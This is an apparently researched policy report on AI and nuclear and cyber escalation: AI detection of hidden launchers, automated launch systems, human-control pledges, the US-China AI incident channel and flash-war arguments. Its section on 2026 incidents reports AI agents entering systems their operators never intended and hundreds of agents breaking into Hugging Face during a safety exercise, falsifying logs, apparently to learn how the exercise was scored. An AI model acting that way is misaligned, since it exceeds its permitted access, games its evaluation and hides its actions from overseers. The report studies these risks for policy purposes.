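A government with a secure second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack, can risk doubting an alarm because it could still retaliate if the alarm were real. Many of these weapons are hidden on submarines or kept moving on trucks to avoid being found. AI could make them easier to find because it can search far more satellite images, radar data and underwater recordings than human analysts can.

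Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of finding each one independently of the others.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Chance of finding all 100 | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

An attacker who can find 90 per cent of the launchers is almost certain to face retaliation. A seemingly small improvement, to 99.9 per cent, might allow the attack to succeed.

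The two sides could draw opposite conclusions from the middle row, leaving the defender afraid of a capability that the attacker would not dare to use. The attacker sees a 63 per cent chance that at least one launcher will survive and destroy a city, which should deter almost anyone. The defender expects to have about one launcher left, whose missiles might not get through the attacker's defences. It also has to guess how good the attacker's sensors are, because the attacker keeps that secret.

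One response to better detection is to build more weapons. If an attacker can find each launcher with 99 per cent probability, its chance of finding all of them is 82 per cent for a force of 20, 37 per cent for 100 and 13 per cent for 200. Chernavskikh and Palayer of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI write in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to worries about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become increasingly autonomous. There are similar worries in the United States. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, that argued for truck-mounted missiles in case AI and better sensors exposed American submarines.

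A frightened state can also plan to fire sooner. Under a policy called launch on warning, it would launch its missiles before the incoming ones landed. It could not wait to see whether an alarm was real, so false alarms would become much more dangerous. In a crisis, it might strike first because it expected to lose its weapons otherwise. This reasoning resembles that of preventive war, except that the state fears losing its weapons within hours rather than falling behind over years.

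### Reasons to doubt that attackers could find everything

An attacker that finds a mobile missile launcher must still destroy it. If an attacker faces 100 launchers, and has a 99 per cent chance of finding each one and a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one it finds, its chance of destroying them all is about 0.2 per cent. The launchers can also move after the attacker fires. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cover 25 kilometres in the half hour a long-range missile takes to arrive. Missile silos are fixed, but they are hardened against nearby explosions, so an attacker needs powerful and accurate weapons for each of them.

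Decoys make the task even harder. Suppose the defender hides its 100 launchers among 900 fakes. Software that correctly dismisses 90 per cent of the fakes will flag the other 90, nearly doubling the number of targets. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks. Iraq used decoys, and a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that the aircraft had destroyed any launchers. Sensors have improved enormously since then, but cheap decoys are also better.

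The calculation also assumes that the attacker finds or misses each launcher independently. But camouflage that hides one launcher from the software will probably hide others, so dozens could survive together. Or a pattern in how a country moves its launchers could reveal them all. An attacker would struggle to know beforehand which to expect, since it can't test its software on an enemy's launchers without that enemy's help.

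Submarines are the hardest to find, because light and radar penetrate seawater poorly and modern submarines are very quiet. But a navy has few of them, so it can't rely on numbers. If five submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each, it will find all five 59 per cent of the time. If the chance is 10 per cent each, it will find all five once in 100,000 attempts. Britain usually has only one armed submarine on patrol, so a breakthrough in detection would hurt Britain more than it would hurt the United States.

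Chernavskikh and Palayer conclude that the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced nuclear states will probably remain survivable in the near term. They think smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. This seems right insofar as numbers and variety protect a force. But a small state that believes it is vulnerable might act rashly even if its larger rival has no plan to attack.

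In two recent cases, attacks on or near nuclear forces did not lead to nuclear use. In May 2025, India struck a Pakistani air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres with cruise missiles that Su and colleagues describe as having AI-based guidance. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. But neither India nor Ukraine was trying to destroy its enemy's whole nuclear arsenal, so these cases are weak evidence of what a state would do if it feared such an attack.

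### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed its leaders. Its details remain secret. According to Depp and Scharre and to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, it reportedly works in four steps:

1. Someone in authority switches it on.
2. Sensors that measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
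3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership, and waits a set time for a signal.
4. If no signal comes, it passes the authority to launch to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter therefore leaves the last step to a person and doesn't need modern AI. Russian officials described it as "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that Russia had improved it.

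The Soviet Perimeter system could make a false alarm less dangerous. A leader who trusts it can wait to see whether missiles land, because retaliation will follow even if the leader dies. The government kept the system secret, which suggests that it wanted to reassure its own leaders more than to frighten the Americans. But if an accidental nuclear explosion coincided with a communications failure during a crisis, an officer who knew almost nothing about what had happened could have to decide whether to launch a nuclear strike.

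The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system because new weapons leave too little time to respond. Depp and Scharre would rather strengthen the forces that could survive an attack. This would also deter an attacker by preserving the ability to retaliate, without adding another way to start a war by mistake.

### Automated threats

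A government could also use automation to make its nuclear threats more believable. A threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to a computer gives up some of the power to back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether this makes threats more effective. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear launch if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

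They surveyed the public twice and Members of Parliament (MPs) once. Each member of the public read one version, while each MP read both in random order. The second and third surveys left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO attacked | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No |
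| Less support for attacking | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

On average, the MPs put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and so more worried about the worst case. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

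In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call effects of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". Many respondents did not change their minds. The experiment also told people that the system was real and switched on, which removed what may be the biggest obstacle to such a threat. A real government would have to convince its rivals of this without showing them the software, and they would know it had reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat can work even if the target only thinks the system might exist.

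The imagined system is also far more dangerous than Perimeter, which waits for a nuclear explosion and then passes the launch decision to a person. The imagined system would respond to a conventional attack based on sensor data alone. If its sensors gave a false alarm once in 10,000 days, leaving it on for a 30-day crisis would carry a 0.3 per cent chance of an accidental nuclear launch. A leader might accept that risk to win a war, but most of the people endangered would have no say in the decision.

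### AI in nuclear systems in 2026

Public evidence suggests that AI has entered nuclear operations slowly. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp judged that the nuclear use of AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They write that the Pentagon is mainly interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They also mention work on using AI to defend against cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network that carries warnings to leaders and orders to the forces.

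Su and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody had directly linked AI to the warning systems that would make launch on warning possible, although many nuclear-armed states had explored the idea. Some of these states are moving toward it. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats.

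Kimball (2026) gives a more alarming account in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describing the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into both conventional forces and nuclear command and control. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. His account may be more accurate for conventional forces than for nuclear ones, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking, especially in China and Russia.

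### What the pledges of human control cover

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Russia included such a pledge in a report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January of that year that it had made none. The table gives one statement for each country, from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026).

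| Country | Year | What people should control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Britain, France and Pakistan | 2024 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| China | 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | 2026 | Nuclear weapons in general, with human judgement playing a "decisive role" |
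| India | 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |

China's pledge came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he would not call it an agreement. The two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, which he still counted as a win by the standards of US-China arms control.

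The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would allow AI to detect an attack, estimate its size and draw up the options. This was partly intentional. Chris McGuire, another former official, told ChinaTalk that banning AI from NC3 altogether would be "profoundly wrong" because the technology could greatly improve early warning.

The American pledge goes further by including actions that inform the president's decision, but it doesn't define which of these are critical. Depp and Scharre ask whether an officer could hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to launch, or would have to examine the data and form a separate judgement. If the algorithm were a language model, its recommendation might change when someone asked again, as Jensen and colleagues found in their simulated crises.

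Russia's promise may not rule out Perimeter, since an officer in a bunker makes the final decision. It is also unclear how any of the pledges apply to Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is developing. A country launches a missile only after deciding to attack, but it could send a drone on patrol before deciding, and would have to rely on the drone's software and communications until it did. Depp and Scharre note that in 2017 the US Army lost contact with a small drone in Arizona, which then flew more than 600 miles to Denver.

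Governments would also struggle to check whether others were keeping their commitments. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) stresses that international limits on AI are hard to verify. An inspector might confirm that a launch console has a button for a person to press, but not that the person would question the information on the screen. The Arms Control Association reports that there are no agreed definitions and that the major nuclear powers are not in active talks on putting the principle into practice.

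Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding ban on automated nuclear launch, because breaking a formal promise has worse consequences for a government than breaking an informal one. They also suggest that countries write the ban into their own laws. Kimball wants regular reports on how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and technical "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Reports and audits could also cover warning systems, which a ban on automated launch would not.

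None of the pledges limits the use of AI to find another country's submarines and launchers. Such a limit would be very hard to negotiate because the same software and satellites also track ordinary military targets. Governments could more easily reduce the harm caused by the fear that their weapons will be found. Kimball recommends moving away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. Each state would have to trust that enough of its weapons would survive an attack, which is easier for the United States or Russia than for Pakistan. But officials would have time to check a warning against what happened on the ground and could catch a false alarm, whether a satellite, an AI model or a person caused it.

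## Incidents caused by AI agents and mistaken for state attacks

Petrov had to decide whether an attack was happening at all. A government that finds an intruder in its computers instead has to work out who did it and why. In 2026, AI agents entered or probed several systems that their operators had not meant them to touch, which gave governments another possible explanation to consider.

An AI agent could lead to conflict if it enters a foreign system while working on a permitted task. A victim that finds traces of the intrusion cannot easily tell an accident from spying, or spying from preparation for sabotage, because all three begin with an intruder exploring the system. The scholar Ben Buchanan called this problem the "cybersecurity dilemma" in a 2017 book. If the victim already expects an attack, it may retaliate for an intrusion nobody ordered, which would be accidental escalation.

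### Three incidents in 2026

All three of these incidents involved agents built with OpenAI's models.

| What the agents reached | When | How it became known | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-public files on Australia's Medicare portal | June | Disclosed in September | Australia publicly blamed an OpenAI agent |
| Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | A US senator opened an inquiry in September |
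| US government websites, which the agents probed | Summer | OpenAI disclosed it in September | OpenAI paused training of its latest models |

None of these incidents caused publicly reported tension between states. Two of the targets were American, as is OpenAI, and the third belonged to a close American ally. The incidents are good evidence that agents can intrude by accident, but they aren't evidence of how China would react if it found an American agent inside one of its ministries.

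According to a Reuters account in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the exercise was scored. An investigator who knew nothing about the exercise would have struggled to guess that motive, because hundreds of coordinated intruders trying to hide their activity look much more like an intelligence service.

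OpenAI itself identified the source of the Hugging Face attack after about a week. The Medicare incident became public after about three months. A military crisis could begin and end within either period.

### Who did it, and on whose orders

Investigators call identifying an intruder "attribution". In 2016, Herbert Lin divided it into three questions: which machine the intrusion came from, which person was operating it, and who was ultimately responsible. Investigators may be able to answer the first within hours from network records, although intruders often work through other people's machines. To answer the second and third, they usually have to compare the intruder's tools and habits with earlier cases, and they sometimes need secret intelligence from inside the attacker's networks.

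The US government took 25 days to publicly blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. It took seven months to blame North Korea for the 2017 WannaCry attack and almost eight to blame Russia for the NotPetya attack that same year. Officials may have reached their conclusions before announcing them, so these intervals may overstate how long attribution took. But even a government that is privately confident about who was responsible may have trouble convincing its allies without revealing how it knows.

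In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. The case is mildly reassuring because the United States did not bomb Iraq in response, but the investigators had time and the culprits lived in friendly countries.

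Some attackers deliberately mislead investigators. The software that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korea, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

AI agents weaken two other clues to who is responsible for an incident. Investigators often treat a large, skilful operation as a sign of state involvement because few other groups can assemble enough capable people, but a company can now start hundreds of agents for a single test. Identifying the model does not show who is responsible either, since customers around the world use the same models. In November 2025, Anthropic, an American company, reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations. A victim who had identified only the model might have blamed the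 United States.

### Whether to believe "our AI did it"

The best evidence that an incident was an accident is usually the operator's records of what it asked the agent to do and what the agent did. A foreign government cannot take those records on trust, because the operator could have edited them. Sharing them in full might also reveal trade secrets or military plans. This is Fearon's problem of private information, since a government would claim that the incident was an accident whether or not it was.

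A government's claim that an intrusion was an accident is more believable when accidents are common. Suppose that governments always admit to accidents and that half of those caught spying falsely claim one. If 1 in 100 intrusions were an accident, the claim would be true only about 2 per cent of the time. If half were accidents, it would be true 67 per cent of the time. More accidents would therefore help honest governments, but they would also make the lie more useful. If half of all intrusions were accidents but every government caught spying told the lie, the claim would be true only half the time.

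Governments have already deflected blame onto private hackers. In 2017, Vladimir Putin denied that the Russian state had interfered in foreign elections but suggested that "patriotically minded" private hackers might have. An AI agent would be even more convenient to blame, because nobody could arrest it or question it about who gave the orders.

A government could make the claim more believable by doing something a spy would avoid, such as telling the victim about the intrusion before the victim discovers it, and so giving up access. The operator could also let outsiders investigate. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published reports on the Hugging Face attack in August alongside OpenAI's own. The Pentagon and the Chinese army seem very unlikely to give the other side's experts similar access to a military laboratory.

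### Why cyber incidents have rarely led to armed force

States have been breaking into each other's computers for decades without going to war over it, which is the strongest reason to doubt this pathway. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states engaged in cyber conflict between 2001 and 2011, and that most of the incidents were minor.

Public opinion may contribute to this restraint. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack on the United States than after a conventional or nuclear attack, even when the effects were similar. A government that wanted to avoid retaliating for a cyber incident would probably not face overwhelming public pressure to use military force.

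This reluctance may disappear when an attack kills people. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and two colleagues reported in 2021 that only fatal cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation in Britain, Israel and the United States. Survey respondents are also not under the pressure of a real crisis, and leaders may know things that the public does not.

There have been exceptions, but they happened during existing conflicts. In May 2019, while Israel and Hamas were exchanging air strikes and rockets, Israel stopped a cyberattack and shortly afterward bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. An intrusion seems much more likely to intensify a war, or turn a dangerous crisis into one, than to start a war between states that are otherwise at peace.

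### What agents could change

The record comes mostly from operations that people planned, so it is a good guide to AI agents only if the agents behave in roughly the same way. They could differ in number, speed and choice of target.

Accidental intrusions by AI agents could pose a serious risk if there were many of them, even if each was very unlikely to start a conflict. Suppose each intrusion into a foreign government's systems had a 1 in 10,000 chance of provoking an armed response. With ten intrusions a year, the yearly chance of an armed response would be about 0.1 per cent. With 1,000, it would be about 10 per cent. But the risk per intrusion would probably fall as governments got used to them, much as most companies no longer treat every automated scan of their networks as an attack.

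Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued in 2019 that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation because states need a long time to prepare them and cannot be sure of the results. AI agents could shorten that preparation. But people still decide whether to respond with missiles, so they have time to investigate even a fast intrusion unless they have also automated the response.

The most important change seems to be in how targets are chosen. Intelligence services have generally known which foreign systems would be most provocative to enter and could weigh the risk first. An agent trying to complete a task may treat a health portal, an AI company and an air-defence network as equally good places to look for what it needs. Armed forces keep many of their most sensitive systems off the public internet, which makes them harder for an agent to reach, but they cannot isolate everything.

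The danger would be greatest if an agent reached a nuclear warning or command network during a crisis. The victim might think that its enemy was trying to blind it before an attack, and might launch its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them. Nobody has reported such an incident. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. He wants governments to work through such scenarios before one happens.

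### The US–China AI-incident channel

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The idea goes back to talks near San Francisco in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls. Both governments became more interested in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them with its ability to break into computer systems.

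The two official announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are short and almost identical. Both promise the channel and a dialogue on risks and benefits, but neither defines an incident. The American text refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and says the next exchange would take place "by" November, while the Chinese text says "in" November.

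On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides would alert each other directly to serious incidents, and he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

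The most detailed Chinese account is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It says both countries need to find out quickly when a model escapes or gets out of control. It says they should agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how fast to report them, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. It also calls for more countries to have a voice. This may not be Beijing's negotiating position, but it is a more demanding arrangement than the one Bessent described.

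American experts disagree about where to set the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an agent in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that quietly read a ministry's files might not meet Chan's threshold, although a government could mistake it for spying.

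Nobody has publicly confirmed that the November exchange took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, but gave no source for the date. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, published on 3 December and based on South China Morning Post reporting, described the status of the dialogue and the channel as unclear. It also said that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

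Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Even if both sides keep to it, it would not prevent incidents like those of 2026, in which nobody had decided to launch an operation. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

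### Lessons from hotlines and rules at sea

Rival states have set up similar arrangements before, usually after a frightening incident.

| Arrangement | Year | What the two sides agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline | 1963 | Keep a direct link between their leaders |
| US–Soviet accidents agreement | 1971 | Report at once any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon |
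| US–Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement | 1972 | Follow rules when ships and aircraft meet, and review problems regularly |
| US–Russian cyber links | 2013 | Use a telephone line and existing nuclear-risk centres to ask about cyber incidents |
| US–China AI channel | 2026 | Alert each other to serious AI incidents, with no published threshold or procedure |

During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Israel attacked an American intelligence ship by mistake. The United States sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that the Soviets would not think the Americans were joining the war. The message worked well because the White House knew what its aircraft were doing and the Soviets could watch where they went. After an incident caused by an AI agent, the operator's government may not know that anything has happened, and the victim may be unable to check that government's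 explanation.

An AI channel would work more like the 2013 cyber links. In October 2016, the Obama administration used one of them to warn Russia about interference in the US election. But the link provided no way to establish who was responsible, and Russia continued to deny interfering.

The incidents-at-sea agreement required ships to signal their intentions and keep out of each other's way, and naval officers met to review what had gone wrong. Sean Lynn-Jones, a political scientist, called it a "quiet success" in 1985 because dangerous encounters had declined. Its rules suited ships, which fly flags and have captains. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems in 2024, which could serve the same purpose as flags, but an agent that falsifies logs might also hide its identifier.

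China and the United States already have naval arrangements of this kind. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their maritime safety group met in Hawaii in May and again in Shanghai in November. A separate group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The AI dialogue, by contrast, began in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Military officers would have to receive any warning about an agent in a defence network, though trade officials may be well placed to deal with AI companies.

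Governments that meet regularly may still not answer each other in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel staffed by technical experts might be easier to keep open than one between ministers, because answering it would carry less political meaning.

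Triolo points out that both countries would also need rules requiring companies to report incidents to their own governments first. At a Hong Kong forum covered by Free Press Journal, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, also called for mandatory reporting. A modest first agreement could require each government to tell the other the time and target of any intrusion by one of its companies' agents, and confirm that the agent has stopped. The victim could check the time and target against its own records without seeing the company's secrets. Governments would probably still stay silent about agents run by their own intelligence services, which the other side has most reason to fear.

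## How faster decisions make these risks compound

A communication channel for AI incidents helps only if officials have time to use it before their own side responds. AI could shorten that time by letting armed forces find targets, weigh options and strike back faster. AI could also lengthen it by giving leaders faster analysis, if they are free to wait.

### Why each side wants to be faster

Military officers often describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the cycle faster forces its enemy to react to a situation that has already changed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz lists this advantage among the reasons armed forces want AI. A Pentagon official quoted in AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) said the department was focusing on tools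 that speed up strikes by helping troops identify targets faster.

The advantage of fast decisions comes from being faster than the other side. Suppose two navies each need 60 minutes to respond to an incident. If one cuts this to 10 minutes, it gains a 50-minute lead. If the other does the same, the lead disappears, and both have lost 50 minutes in which somebody might have noticed a mistake. This is a social dilemma much like overfishing, because neither navy can safely slow down alone without giving its rival the lead.

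Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described this pressure to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. He cited Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

The best measurements of a speed race come from high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarises a study by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim of two investments that track the same index of American shares. When the price of one moves first, a trader can profit by buying or selling the other before it catches up. The median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but they were just as profitable in 2011 as in 2005, so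 traders had to be much faster to make the same profit. One company spent $300 million on a cable that cut the transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and within a few years microwave links were replacing it.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Their data covered 43 trading days and 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, and included failed orders, so they could see both winners and losers. Shares in each of the largest companies had about one race a minute, and races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Each race was worth very little, but together they made up about a fifth of all trading. The researchers estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake across the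 world's stock markets.

In a trading race, even the smallest lead wins, but many military tasks only require being fast enough. A ship has to fire its interceptor in time to stop an incoming missile, and firing a second earlier than necessary gains it little. The pressure to keep getting faster is probably strongest where each side thinks it could disarm the other by striking first, which Jervis also considered the most dangerous case.

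### Why speed magnifies the rules of reply

Suppose two sides exchange blows and the first has a force of 1. The table shows the force of the latest blow after an hour, depending on how strongly and how often they reply.

| Force of each reply compared with the last | One reply an hour | One reply every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.2 | 8.9 |
| The same | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 times | 0.9 | 0.28 |

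Whether a clash escalates or dies down depends on each side's rules for responding, and faster responses make either outcome happen sooner. For example, two air-defence systems that only shoot down incoming drones could react within seconds and still bring a clash to an end.

A faster exchange also escalates further before people can step in. If officials need half an hour to understand the situation, they can act before the first reply in the hourly exchange. In the faster exchange, six replies will have tripled the force of the blows by then.

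As in Richardson's arms race, one restrained side can hold back the other. If one side replies with 1.2 times the force it received and the other with 0.8 times, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.96, and the exchange slowly fades. But a real exchange would not follow a fixed multiplier for long, because forces run out of ammunition and leaders may become more cautious, or angrier, as losses grow.

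### The 2010 Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to a collapse in American share prices that largely reversed in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official investigation's account. At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other traders rapidly bought and resold the contracts, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster.

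By 2:45 p.m., the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The Chicago exchange's software then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they had almost fully recovered.

Some individual shares and funds kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels.

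Schapiro (2010), then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told the US Senate that the Dow Jones index was down about 3.9 per cent by 2:42 and lost a further 5.49 per cent in the next five minutes. The total fall was therefore about 9.2 per cent. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, overstates how sudden the fall was by putting all of it into five minutes.

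The same article calls high-frequency traders the main drivers of the crash, but Kirilenko and colleagues' results suggest a more complicated cause. They found that the fastest traders followed the same pattern as on the previous three days, even as prices fell. Together, these traders and the other short-term dealers never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. Rules that worked on ordinary days failed when there were too few buyers, which could happen without any program malfunctioning.

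CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. It has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing of the recovery supports its claim. The SEC then worked with the exchanges on similar pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far.

War lacks several of the things that helped the market recover. An exchange can stop every trader at once, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters. In a war, no authority can stop both armies, nobody can undo a missile strike, and a weakened army may attract another attack.

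In other ways, war is less prone to sudden collapse than a market, because ships and troops take hours or days to move while shares change hands in an instant. A military exchange can run at the speed of a market only if the weapons are already within range or the exchange takes place between computers.

### The case for a flash war, and the reply

Scharre uses the Flash Crash to explain a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another and escalate a conflict before people can intervene. Since the 1980s, warships have had defences with an automatic mode that shoots down missiles arriving too fast for the crew to handle. Scharre expects such automated combat to spread over several decades, until thousands of drones on each side are finding targets and adapting to each other's moves. Officers could then change the general instructions but not control each action. He knows of no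 good military equivalent of a trading halt.

The weakest step in this argument is the inference that a fast battle would lead to a fast war. Drones fighting over a strait might destroy each other in minutes, but they cannot bomb a capital unless somebody has given them the range, weapons and permission to do so. Escalation beyond the original battle would normally need new orders from people.

Horowitz describes a government that fears a high-speed conventional war would defeat it before it could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Such a government might plan to launch on warning, or give commanders advance authority to launch. Time pressure also pushes people to rely on intuition instead of slower reasoning. Fast battles could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if humans still made every nuclear decision.

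Horowitz also gives the case against this. Armed forces want weapons that work, test them strictly and dislike losing control of them, and leaders generally want to keep their options open. Faster detection could give leaders more time to think. If a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive and officers need eight minutes to detect and assess it, the leader has seven minutes to decide. If AI cuts the officers' work to two minutes, the leader has 13.

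The rival could eliminate this extra time, for example by moving its launchers closer. If the flight time falls to nine minutes, the leader has seven again. The leader also has to trust the faster assessment by the right amount. Horowitz expects the greatest danger early on, when people are likely to trust a new system more than they should. Later they may trust a good system too little, and fail to benefit when it correctly identifies a false alarm.

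The two arguments are partly about different uses of AI. Detecting an attack sooner gives the defender more time without taking any from the other side, while striking sooner leaves the victim less time. But one system can do both, because software that identifies a launch in seconds can also recommend a target just as quickly. Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence to say which effect will be larger.

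### Tempo and escalation in the Iran war

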